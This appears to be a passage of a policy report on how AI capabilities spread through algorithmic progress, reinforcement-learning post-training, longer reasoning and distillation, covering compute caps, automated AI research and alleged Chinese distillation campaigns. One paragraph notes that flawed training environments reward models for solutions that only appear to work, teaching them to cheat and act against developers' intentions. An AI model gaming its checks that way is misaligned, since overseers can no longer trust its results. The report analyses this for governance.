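The gap in scores grows for about two years and then closes, while the ratio of errors, calculated from the same scores, keeps growing. Which column matters depends on how much harm each error prevents or each extra success allows.

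### One danger of each kind

Some biological dangers probably stop growing much once models reach a certain capability. A model that can reliably guide a novice through making a known pathogen can already cause most of the harm that such advice can cause, and a model with a thousand times the compute can't guide the same novice much more reliably. If so, developers on modest budgets will eventually have models that are about as dangerous in this respect as the leading developer's. Restricting their compute would delay them but not stop them, and the value of the delay depends on how governments use it, for example to screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile vaccines.

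Cyberattacks on defended networks look unbounded in several ways. Fogelson and colleagues mention the number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of the attack, and the ability to adapt as defenders respond. The number of steps in an attack also looks unbounded. If each step independently fails with probability e, a model has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps in a row. That is about 69 steps at a 1% failure rate, and halving the failure rate doubles the number of steps. A lead in compute can therefore remain valuable indefinitely, both to an attacker and to a defender who has the better model.

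The same skill can be used in both bounded tasks and contests. Breaking into one particular old system is a bounded task, and models trained with little compute will learn to do it. Staying ahead of a security team that also uses AI is a contest, in which even a tiny lead may decide the outcome. Fogelson and colleagues say their theorem does not cover such contests. The theorem also doesn't specify how long catching up takes, and in the example above the small developer is further behind after two years than at the start.

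### Would a cap on compute stop the discoveries?

If better algorithms spread dangerous capabilities, governments might try to slow the research, for example by limiting the compute available for experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each. About half could still have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 (2019), and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing some of them took many chips for a short time.

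These figures cover only the experiments in the published papers, so they leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished discoveries at closed laboratories. However, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully than these researchers had to. The total computation required was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation that needs substantial computation will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a less extreme cap might then have some effect.

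Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some innovations matter more than others, so a simple count of innovations can mislead. The Transformer, the largest single gain in their reconstruction, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop on one machine with eight chips of the time, which had about a hundredth of the capacity that the eight-H100 limit would allow. The second-largest, the Chinchilla rule, needed far more. Training Chinchilla itself took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, some 15,000 times as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. A tight cap would have let researchers invent the Transformer, but not use it at the scale where it saves the most compute.

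A cap might also make it harder to recognise a good idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers can test a method at one scale if its saving is constant, but have to test it at many if the saving depends on scale. Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Somebody with eight chips could have little way of knowing which ideas would work in a frontier model.

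### Secrecy, publication and people who change jobs

Companies already protect some of their methods. When METR studied AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other developers. The differences in efficiency between developers, covered in the previous section, also suggest that some know-how stays inside companies for a while. But secrecy makes governance harder, because it also keeps outsiders from checking how fast a company is advancing.

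Published research, by contrast, spreads quickly and permanently. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced for DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek. The other twelve came from researchers elsewhere who had openly published their methods. If leading laboratories stopped publishing, followers would have to rediscover more for themselves, which would slow them down. But Fogelson and colleagues' result would still hold in the long run as long as the methods available to followers kept improving at some steady rate.

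Trade-secret law is a limited barrier. A company can sue someone who steals its methods or breaks a duty of confidence, but a rival is generally free to discover the same method independently or work it out from a product. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. A researcher who changes jobs can't lawfully take documents or specific secrets, but she will still remember which approaches failed. American courts may not deter a rival abroad.

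Secrecy therefore seems most useful for gaining months over rivals who could use the secret if they had it. A method that helps only in a run of 10^26 FLOP is of little use to a small group, even if it is public.

### When AI does the research

All these barriers depend on human researchers making the discoveries. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests this is changing. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

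METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI tends to do best. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

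If efficiency also improved at the doubled pace, the times in the table for the 10^26 FLOP capability would halve. A larger acceleration depends on how much efficiency each further round of research adds. Economists of AI describe this with a number r, defined so that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above one and AI does the research, each improvement enables a bigger one and progress speeds up without new chips. If r is below one, progress from this source gradually slows.

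Published estimates of r lie on both sides of one. Anson Ho points out that they assumed efficiency gains of only threefold a year, and that a rate nearer tenfold would make the estimates several times higher. They also don't account for the possibility that past gains came from growing compute, which would make research effort look more productive than it was. On balance, he thinks a runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15%, which is low but still high enough that a regulator should consider it.

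Controls on researchers' emigration wouldn't stop AI systems from doing research abroad, because copies of a model can run wherever there are chips. Their experiments still need compute, though, so restrictions on chips might limit automated research better than restrictions on people would.

### How long governments have

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how these trends affect whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they later decided they had to. It describes a hypothetical international agreement that bans training runs above a compute threshold and places large groups of chips under supervision. Each gain in efficiency would weaken the agreement, because governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and a dangerous run would eventually fit on clusters too small to supervise. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough for such a run, controls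 on compute would no longer work.

Barnett concludes that any halt lasting more than a few months would probably need restrictions on research as well. Governments could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that recruited many of them might be noticed. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and a state could hide its own programme as easily as it hides other military work.

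Early action is urgent because some losses would be hard to undo. Barnett rates a company's political influence or a failure of chip monitoring as reversible, but continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method that people already know. Training a model that can automate AI research would be just as hard to reverse, since other states could never be sure that its developer had deleted every copy. Nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment, so the paper recommends starting early with measures that don't themselves stop development, including tracking chips, monitoring what leading models can do and opening talks between the United States and China.

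The argument against delay is strong, but it doesn't show how much time is left. At the rates in the table, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would come within reach of a single server in two to nine years, and the nine-year figure depends on an extrapolation that might fail. Barnett's reasoning also applies most clearly to capabilities that nobody has reached yet. For capabilities that already exist, a small group that can get a finished model doesn't have to wait for training to become cheaper.

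## How much can post-training and longer reasoning add to an existing model?

Developers can keep improving a model long after pretraining ends. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) were almost equally good at predicting unseen code. But GPT-4 was mainly a chatbot, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* presents the later model as an agent for complex work and quotes software companies that found it exceptional at data analysis. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress between the two models came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

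Customer quotes in a launch announcement are weak evidence, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) has better figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all came after the change. It gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
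| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses were nearly equal, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table, but o1 and o3 both scored higher. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, therefore treats loss as a guide to the least a model can do, not the most.

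### How practice on checkable tasks produces a reasoning model

The jump from GPT-4o to o3 came largely from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical setup in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 53,000 mathematics problems with known answers. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, with room for about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each solution. Software checked the final answers and gave each attempt a reward.

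In a common version of the method, the software then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. The updated model then tries more problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

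The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. The model can write down intermediate results to use later, and it can catch some mistakes by checking its work. Attempts that include these habits succeed more often, so training strengthens them, and the model gradually learns to reason at length.

This only works if the model already succeeds sometimes. When all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model get at it. That may understate what RL does. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which a long RL run taught a small model to solve problems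 in ways its base model could not.

### What the gain is worth in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same benefit as improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompts, access to tools and fine-tuning. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

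Reasoning models seem to have gained far more than that. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on Ho, Denain and colleagues' capability scale, and about 13 points above it on the index in the table above, where Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150. At that ratio, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are worth about 0.95 units. Llama models gained an average of 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute, so o3's gain is equivalent to roughly 270 times the compute. With the slope for the newest Llama generation, it would be about 2,400 times.

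These figures are crude because they combine two versions of the index and extrapolate from Llama to OpenAI's models. They also reflect more than training, since o3 uses much more compute per answer than GPT-4o. But even the lower figure is more than ten times the twentyfold gain that stood out in 2023.

The gain is probably smaller for work that software can't check. Epoch AI measured a one-off jump and two- to threefold faster progress once reasoning models arrived, but these gains were mostly in mathematics and programming.

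Ivanov estimated how much open-weight models keep improving when pretraining loss stays the same. Across 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the capability score at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (plausible range 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower pretraining loss. If the same holds for closed models, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply directly under such a limit, because developers would put more effort into everything else.

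### What DeepSeek-R1's training cost leaves out

DeepSeek-AI later estimated that turning its base model into the reasoning model R1 cost about $294,000, assuming its Nvidia H800 chips rent for $2 an hour. Most of this was for R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

The same percentage implies that pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.3 million at the same rental price. The $294,000 excludes that cost because R1's training started from the finished model. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.

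Whether to count the cost of the base model depends on the actor. DeepSeek had to pay for that model, so its total cost was many times higher than $294,000. But DeepSeek published the weights, so someone who wanted to repeat the RL stage could start from the same model for free. They would pay close to $294,000 for compute on a successful run, provided they already knew what to do.

### How performance grows with RL compute

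Developers could forecast the results of pretraining long before they could do the same for RL. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips looking for a comparable rule. They found that a model's success rate on problems kept out of training follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, and R0 is the success rate at the start. A is the success rate the run would approach if it continued indefinitely, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the best recipe tested, B was about 2, so a run with three times M gets 90% of the possible gain and a run with ten times M gets 99%. After that, more of the same training adds almost nothing, and a developer needs a better recipe or a better base model to improve further.

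The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and used it to accurately predict the results of the next 50,000. ScaleRL had a ceiling of 61%, higher than the recipes they tested from DeepSeek and other companies. Some small technical choices had large effects. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The chips generating attempts and the chips updating the weights had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and the extra precision reduced the mismatch. Other methods did well in short runs but levelled off lower in long ones.

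A larger base model helped more than most of these choices. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters on each token, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also found that models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL, and that models trained on more text improved faster as RL continued. The study combined an RL scaling law with the Chinchilla formula to compare 400 ways of dividing each compute budget. The best share for RL rose with the budget, but the best amount of pretraining text stayed close to the Chinchilla rule. The most capable model for a given budget therefore needs both pretraining and RL, and an actor who can afford only RL depends on the quality of someone else's base model.

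Other work suggests that RL is still less predictable than pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most developers run out of compute long before the curve flattens. Within their budgets, a simpler rule fits: each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the success rate. Forecasts from either rule were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, which are closer to what a hacking agent does. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. It also found that results depend on how well the problems suit the base model, so a recipe that works for one model may need adjusting for the next.

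RL has taken a growing share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for Grok 4 in mid-2025. Ord puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. If R1-Zero's RL used compute equal to 3.75% of the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4's post-training used about 800 times as much.

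In Ord's view, all this RL did not clearly make Grok 4 much better, perhaps because RL is so inefficient for frontier models. A model may write 14,000 tokens and learn only whether its answer was right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction on every token. Few leading companies publish how they now divide their compute. According to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that total includes RL, as it should, Anthropic reached the frontier with smaller RL runs than Grok 4's.

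### Buying accuracy with longer reasoning

Once a model has learned to reason at length, a user can pay for more reasoning on a particular problem. The model can write a longer chain of steps, or make several attempts and choose among them. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success and software can recognise a right answer, the model has a 65% chance of finding one within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 44. Without such a check, extra attempts help less, because the user doesn't know which answer to trust.

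Ord cites an estimate that using 10 times the inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, though the benefit often levels off after a few tenfold increases. He suggests, for example, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. At the rates he cites, that much inference would make the model equivalent to one trained with anywhere from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. His example is therefore plausible, but a regulator couldn't rely on it to predict what a given model will do.

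The amount of compute at which the gains level off also changes from model to model. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, performance was still rising at the largest budget tested.

Extra inference is affordable for a few problems even when it would be too expensive for millions. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $100.

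### If developers spend the compute on answering

Ord considers how AI governance would change if most new compute went into running models for users. If each task took 100 times as much inference, a company with a fixed number of chips could use its best model on only 1% as many tasks at once. The first models to match human workers might then cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments some time to study them before they spread widely.

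Stolen or published weights would also be worth less to anyone who wanted to use them at scale, because they would still have to pay for inference. But someone who needed good answers to only a few questions, for example about a biological weapon, could afford the extra compute. More models, including older and smaller ones, would then be good enough for that purpose.

The cost of inference limits some attacks more than others. A person planning one biological attack might need a few hundred difficult answers. A criminal gang attacking thousands of company networks needs a capable agent working on each, so the price of inference limits how many it can attack. Restricting access to chips or cloud services would therefore affect the gang more than the person planning a biological attack.

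Such restrictions would also be harder to enforce. Training works best when the chips are in one place, but inference can be spread across many smaller data centres. Ord expects this to weaken monitoring of large sites, checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips. He also warns that a model below a training-compute threshold could perform like one above it. He would still keep thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

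### If developers spend the compute on training

A developer can instead use long reasoning to make the next model better. The developer has the current model reason at length about many problems, then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. The developer can then have the new model reason at length and repeat the process.

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. It started with only the rules of the game. It played better when it searched thousands of positions before each move than it did without search, and DeepMind then trained it to predict the moves that the search had chosen. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it was rated 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even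 without search, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

Nobody knows whether the same loop would improve a language model nearly as much. Much useful work lacks the clear win or loss that ends every game of Go. The loop might also stall after a few rounds, or work only in mathematics and programming. When Ord wrote, in October 2025, no laboratory was known to have used it successfully on a language model.

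If it does work, outsiders may not see the progress. A company can keep improving a model and using it internally without releasing it, and some legal duties begin only when a model goes on the market. According to Faisal, the lowest point on Anthropic's published loss curve belongs to a system that the company uses internally and has not released.

Ord wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and one of his scenarios assumes that base models stay at roughly the level of GPT-5. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the return of better pretraining at OpenAI to GPT-5.3, so that assumption no longer holds for OpenAI. RL achieves more when it starts from a better base model, and a better reasoning model makes better use of inference, so the leading developers can now gain from pretraining, RL and inference at once.

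### Is post-training know-how a chokepoint?

The basic post-training method is too widely known for any government to withdraw it. DeepSeek-AI published how it trained R1, and Khatri and colleagues published ScaleRL, which combines existing techniques, along with code for predicting how a training run will go. A company can also make large gains without a new base model, as Z.ai did in hacking with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot probably did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

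But Z.ai and Moonshot are established model developers, so their results don't show that a handful of people could do the same. The cheap examples, such as R1, mostly involve mathematics and short programming problems, where the training material is little more than a list of questions with answers. To train an agent, a developer has to build environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a software project or an office computer. Each one needs tasks, tools and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded.

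Anthropic says it has thousands of these environments, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's proposal. Building so many takes staff and time. If the checking program accepts a solution that only appears to work, training rewards deception as well as real successes and can teach the model to cheat. Anthropic says there is evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan therefore worries that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more RL and make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions.

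The engineering is also harder than a published recipe suggests. Khatri and colleagues found that training with some design choices became unstable after about 4,000 chip-hours. Their experiments together used several times as much compute as their largest single run, which took 100,000 chip-hours. A newcomer can now skip many of those experiments by reading the paper, but would have to do similar work for tasks that nobody has written about.

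How much post-training adds to a dangerous capability depends heavily on how easily software can judge success. A training environment for hacking can be a deliberately vulnerable computer with a secret file on it, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the file. Anyone with ordinary security skills can build one, although realistic company networks take much more work. In biology, laboratory experiments are too slow and expensive to judge millions of attempts. Post-training know-how is therefore likely to spread hacking ability sooner than the ability to design a new pathogen.

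Know-how is also a poor target for controls. Most of an RL run consists of a model generating answers, as it does when serving customers, so it would be hard to tell from outside a data centre which of the two was happening. A government could restrict a company's private collection of RL environments as it restricts other sensitive files, but it couldn't stop another company from building its own.

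Private environments and experienced staff probably give the first developer a lead of some months. A rival with a good open-weight base model can close much of that gap if it has the chips and can hire experienced people. A small group could afford an R1-sized training run on a narrow, checkable task, but would struggle to build a general agent. It usually doesn't need to, because it can download or rent models that have already been post-trained and pay only for inference.

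## How much capability can be copied through a model's outputs?

A developer can pay to use a leading rival's model, save the answers and train its own model on them. This practice, called distillation, gives the developer part of what the rival's post-training achieved without building the same environments or repeating the same experiments. Developers routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its fast, cheap Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms, and about how much capability they gain.

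### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The original method, which Google researchers published in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. For each token, a language model gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, which may have 200,000 entries. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ p_T(v) × ln p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "fever" 60%, "cough" 30% and "rash" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. The loss is 0.97, and it falls to its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. From this one token the student learns that "cough" was a reasonable alternative and "rash" a less likely one.

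An outsider with paid access can rarely use this method, because commercial services return text or, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Only someone with the weights or the developer's help can get the full list of probabilities.

An outsider can train on the teacher's written answers instead, as if a person had written them. Each answer shows only the token the teacher chose. Over many answers, though, "fever" and "cough" appear as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, so the average loss is the same as in the formula. The student can therefore learn the same thing, but it needs more examples. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

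An outsider can also have the teacher grade the student's own attempts and use the grades as rewards in RL. This corrects mistakes the student makes, many of which never appear in a strong teacher's answers. The teacher can also grade qualities that software can't check, such as whether a report is well argued. The outsider only needs to send a prompt containing the attempt and a marking scheme.

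### What a thousand examples can do

The s1 experiment of 2025 showed that a student model may need as few as 1,000 written answers. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They obtained a worked solution to each from a reasoning version of Google's Gemini, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

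The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The fine-tuned model solved 15, and 17 when software kept it reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples took more than 50 times as much chip time and gave a score of 16. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples gave only 11, so careful selection seems to have mattered, although a test with 30 problems can't measure small differences reliably.

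A thousand solutions are far too few to teach a model mathematics. Qwen2.5 had already learned it from up to 18 trillion tokens of text, which took about 350,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning. The examples mainly taught the model to work through a problem at length and check its steps, so it made better use of what it had learned. The same examples would improve a weak base model much less, and they couldn't supply a large body of missing facts.

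More examples still help. DeepSeek-AI trained a model of the same size from the same Qwen family on about 800,000 answers, most of them reasoning generated with R1. The trained model solved 73% of the AIME 2024 problems. When the company instead gave that base model a long RL run, it solved only 47%. For a model of this size, training on a stronger model's outputs worked better than RL alone and took less compute.

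### What Anthropic and the US government reported

These experiments had permission or used the developer's own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid using the model to train competitors. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against marking schemes and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

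eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic wrote to two US senators in June, attributing more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave a much higher figure for a longer period. The two periods partly overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

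| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
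| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

SenseTime, the seventh company in the September report, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

All these counts come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has verified them. They also cover different activities. Some of the exchanges in the September report were requests from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own customers, which Anthropic says the two companies silently passed to Claude. Moonshot kept at least some of these for training, but the number can't be determined from the count.

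In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes its spokesperson describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too.

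Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

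The review is evidence that the practice is common, and it doesn't rely on Anthropic or the US government. It is weaker evidence of the alleged fraud, because researchers don't usually report using fake accounts in their papers. Government documents recommended distillation as a way to make AI cheaper but did not instruct companies to distil American models.

### Half a per cent of a training run

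If each exchange contained 5,000 tokens, sixteen million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of a pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would total 750 million tokens, or 0.005% of the run, and Alibaba's 151 million would total about 755 billion, or 5%.

The 5,000 figure is an assumption and may be too low for long coding sessions. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic has since turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Even so, the teacher's text would probably be a small part of the student's training data.

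Distillation could still matter a lot despite the small share, because a token of post-training data can change a model's behaviour far more than a token of web text. The s1 dataset had only 1,000 examples, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be enough for 150 datasets of that size, and the whole 16 million for 16,000. Developers also choose what to ask, so they can use every exchange to target skills their own model lacks.

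Some exchanges also lead to much more training than their length suggests. Anthropic says distillers use Claude to write tens of thousands of RL tasks as well as to answer questions. If the student model makes 16 long attempts at each task, as in Khatri and colleagues' setup, one task can produce up to 192,000 tokens of practice each time it is used. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but it can determine which attempts the training reinforces.

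But many exchanges are probably worth little. Some will repeat what the student can already do, and others will contain errors. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of the exchanges in one ten-day period just to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, favour strong action against distillation but call the amount of ability it transfers "unclear and disputed". They write that adding another model's outputs to a training run is a research problem in itself and doesn't always improve the result.

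The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of what a developer gained. A better measure would compare two models that are identical except that one trained on the teacher's answers. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no scores.

In October it published a narrower result. 许 reports that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in software projects, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Access to the full reasoning raised the score by 8.6 points compared with summaries. The total gain from distillation could be much larger or only slightly larger, depending on how well the student did before training.

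### The main reason, or one of several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the operations of Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner, who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, is closer to the second view. She told the Senate in April 2026 that Chinese companies clearly distil American models and benefit from it, but that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they can follow so quickly. It can speed up or replace some stages of development, mostly the production of training data, but it can't reproduce a whole model. She warned against basing policy on the idea that Chinese progress rests on theft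 alone, because Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative". She also pointed to other ways American secrets leak. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and shortly before her testimony hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American laboratories.

The history of the gap fits either view. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index. It fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If distillation were the main reason the gap narrowed, we might expect it to have kept shrinking in 2025, as the alleged campaigns continued. But American laboratories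 could also have sped up that year. SCSP itself cautions that the narrowing doesn't prove distillation caused it.

It is also unclear when large-scale distillation began. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* mentions that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. That was before R1, so distillation may have contributed to the model that nearly closed the gap.

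Both sides have reasons to favour their own account. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and if Chinese progress depends on copying, it is not evidence that the controls have failed. Chinese developers want credit for their own engineering.

*MAI-Thinking-1* describes a capable model that Microsoft AI built without a rival's outputs, which suggests that distillation isn't necessary. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them on each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, leaving out all synthetic data and trying to remove AI-written pages. Microsoft then used RL to teach the model to reason, without any examples of another model's reasoning. It scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard programming test, and Microsoft considers it competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 across a wide range of tests.

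Training the base model took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, including the 3.55 trillion tokens it was trained on after the main run. This is somewhat less compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used. A developer with this much compute can therefore build a strong reasoning model without copying another model, if it also has enough skilled staff and good data.

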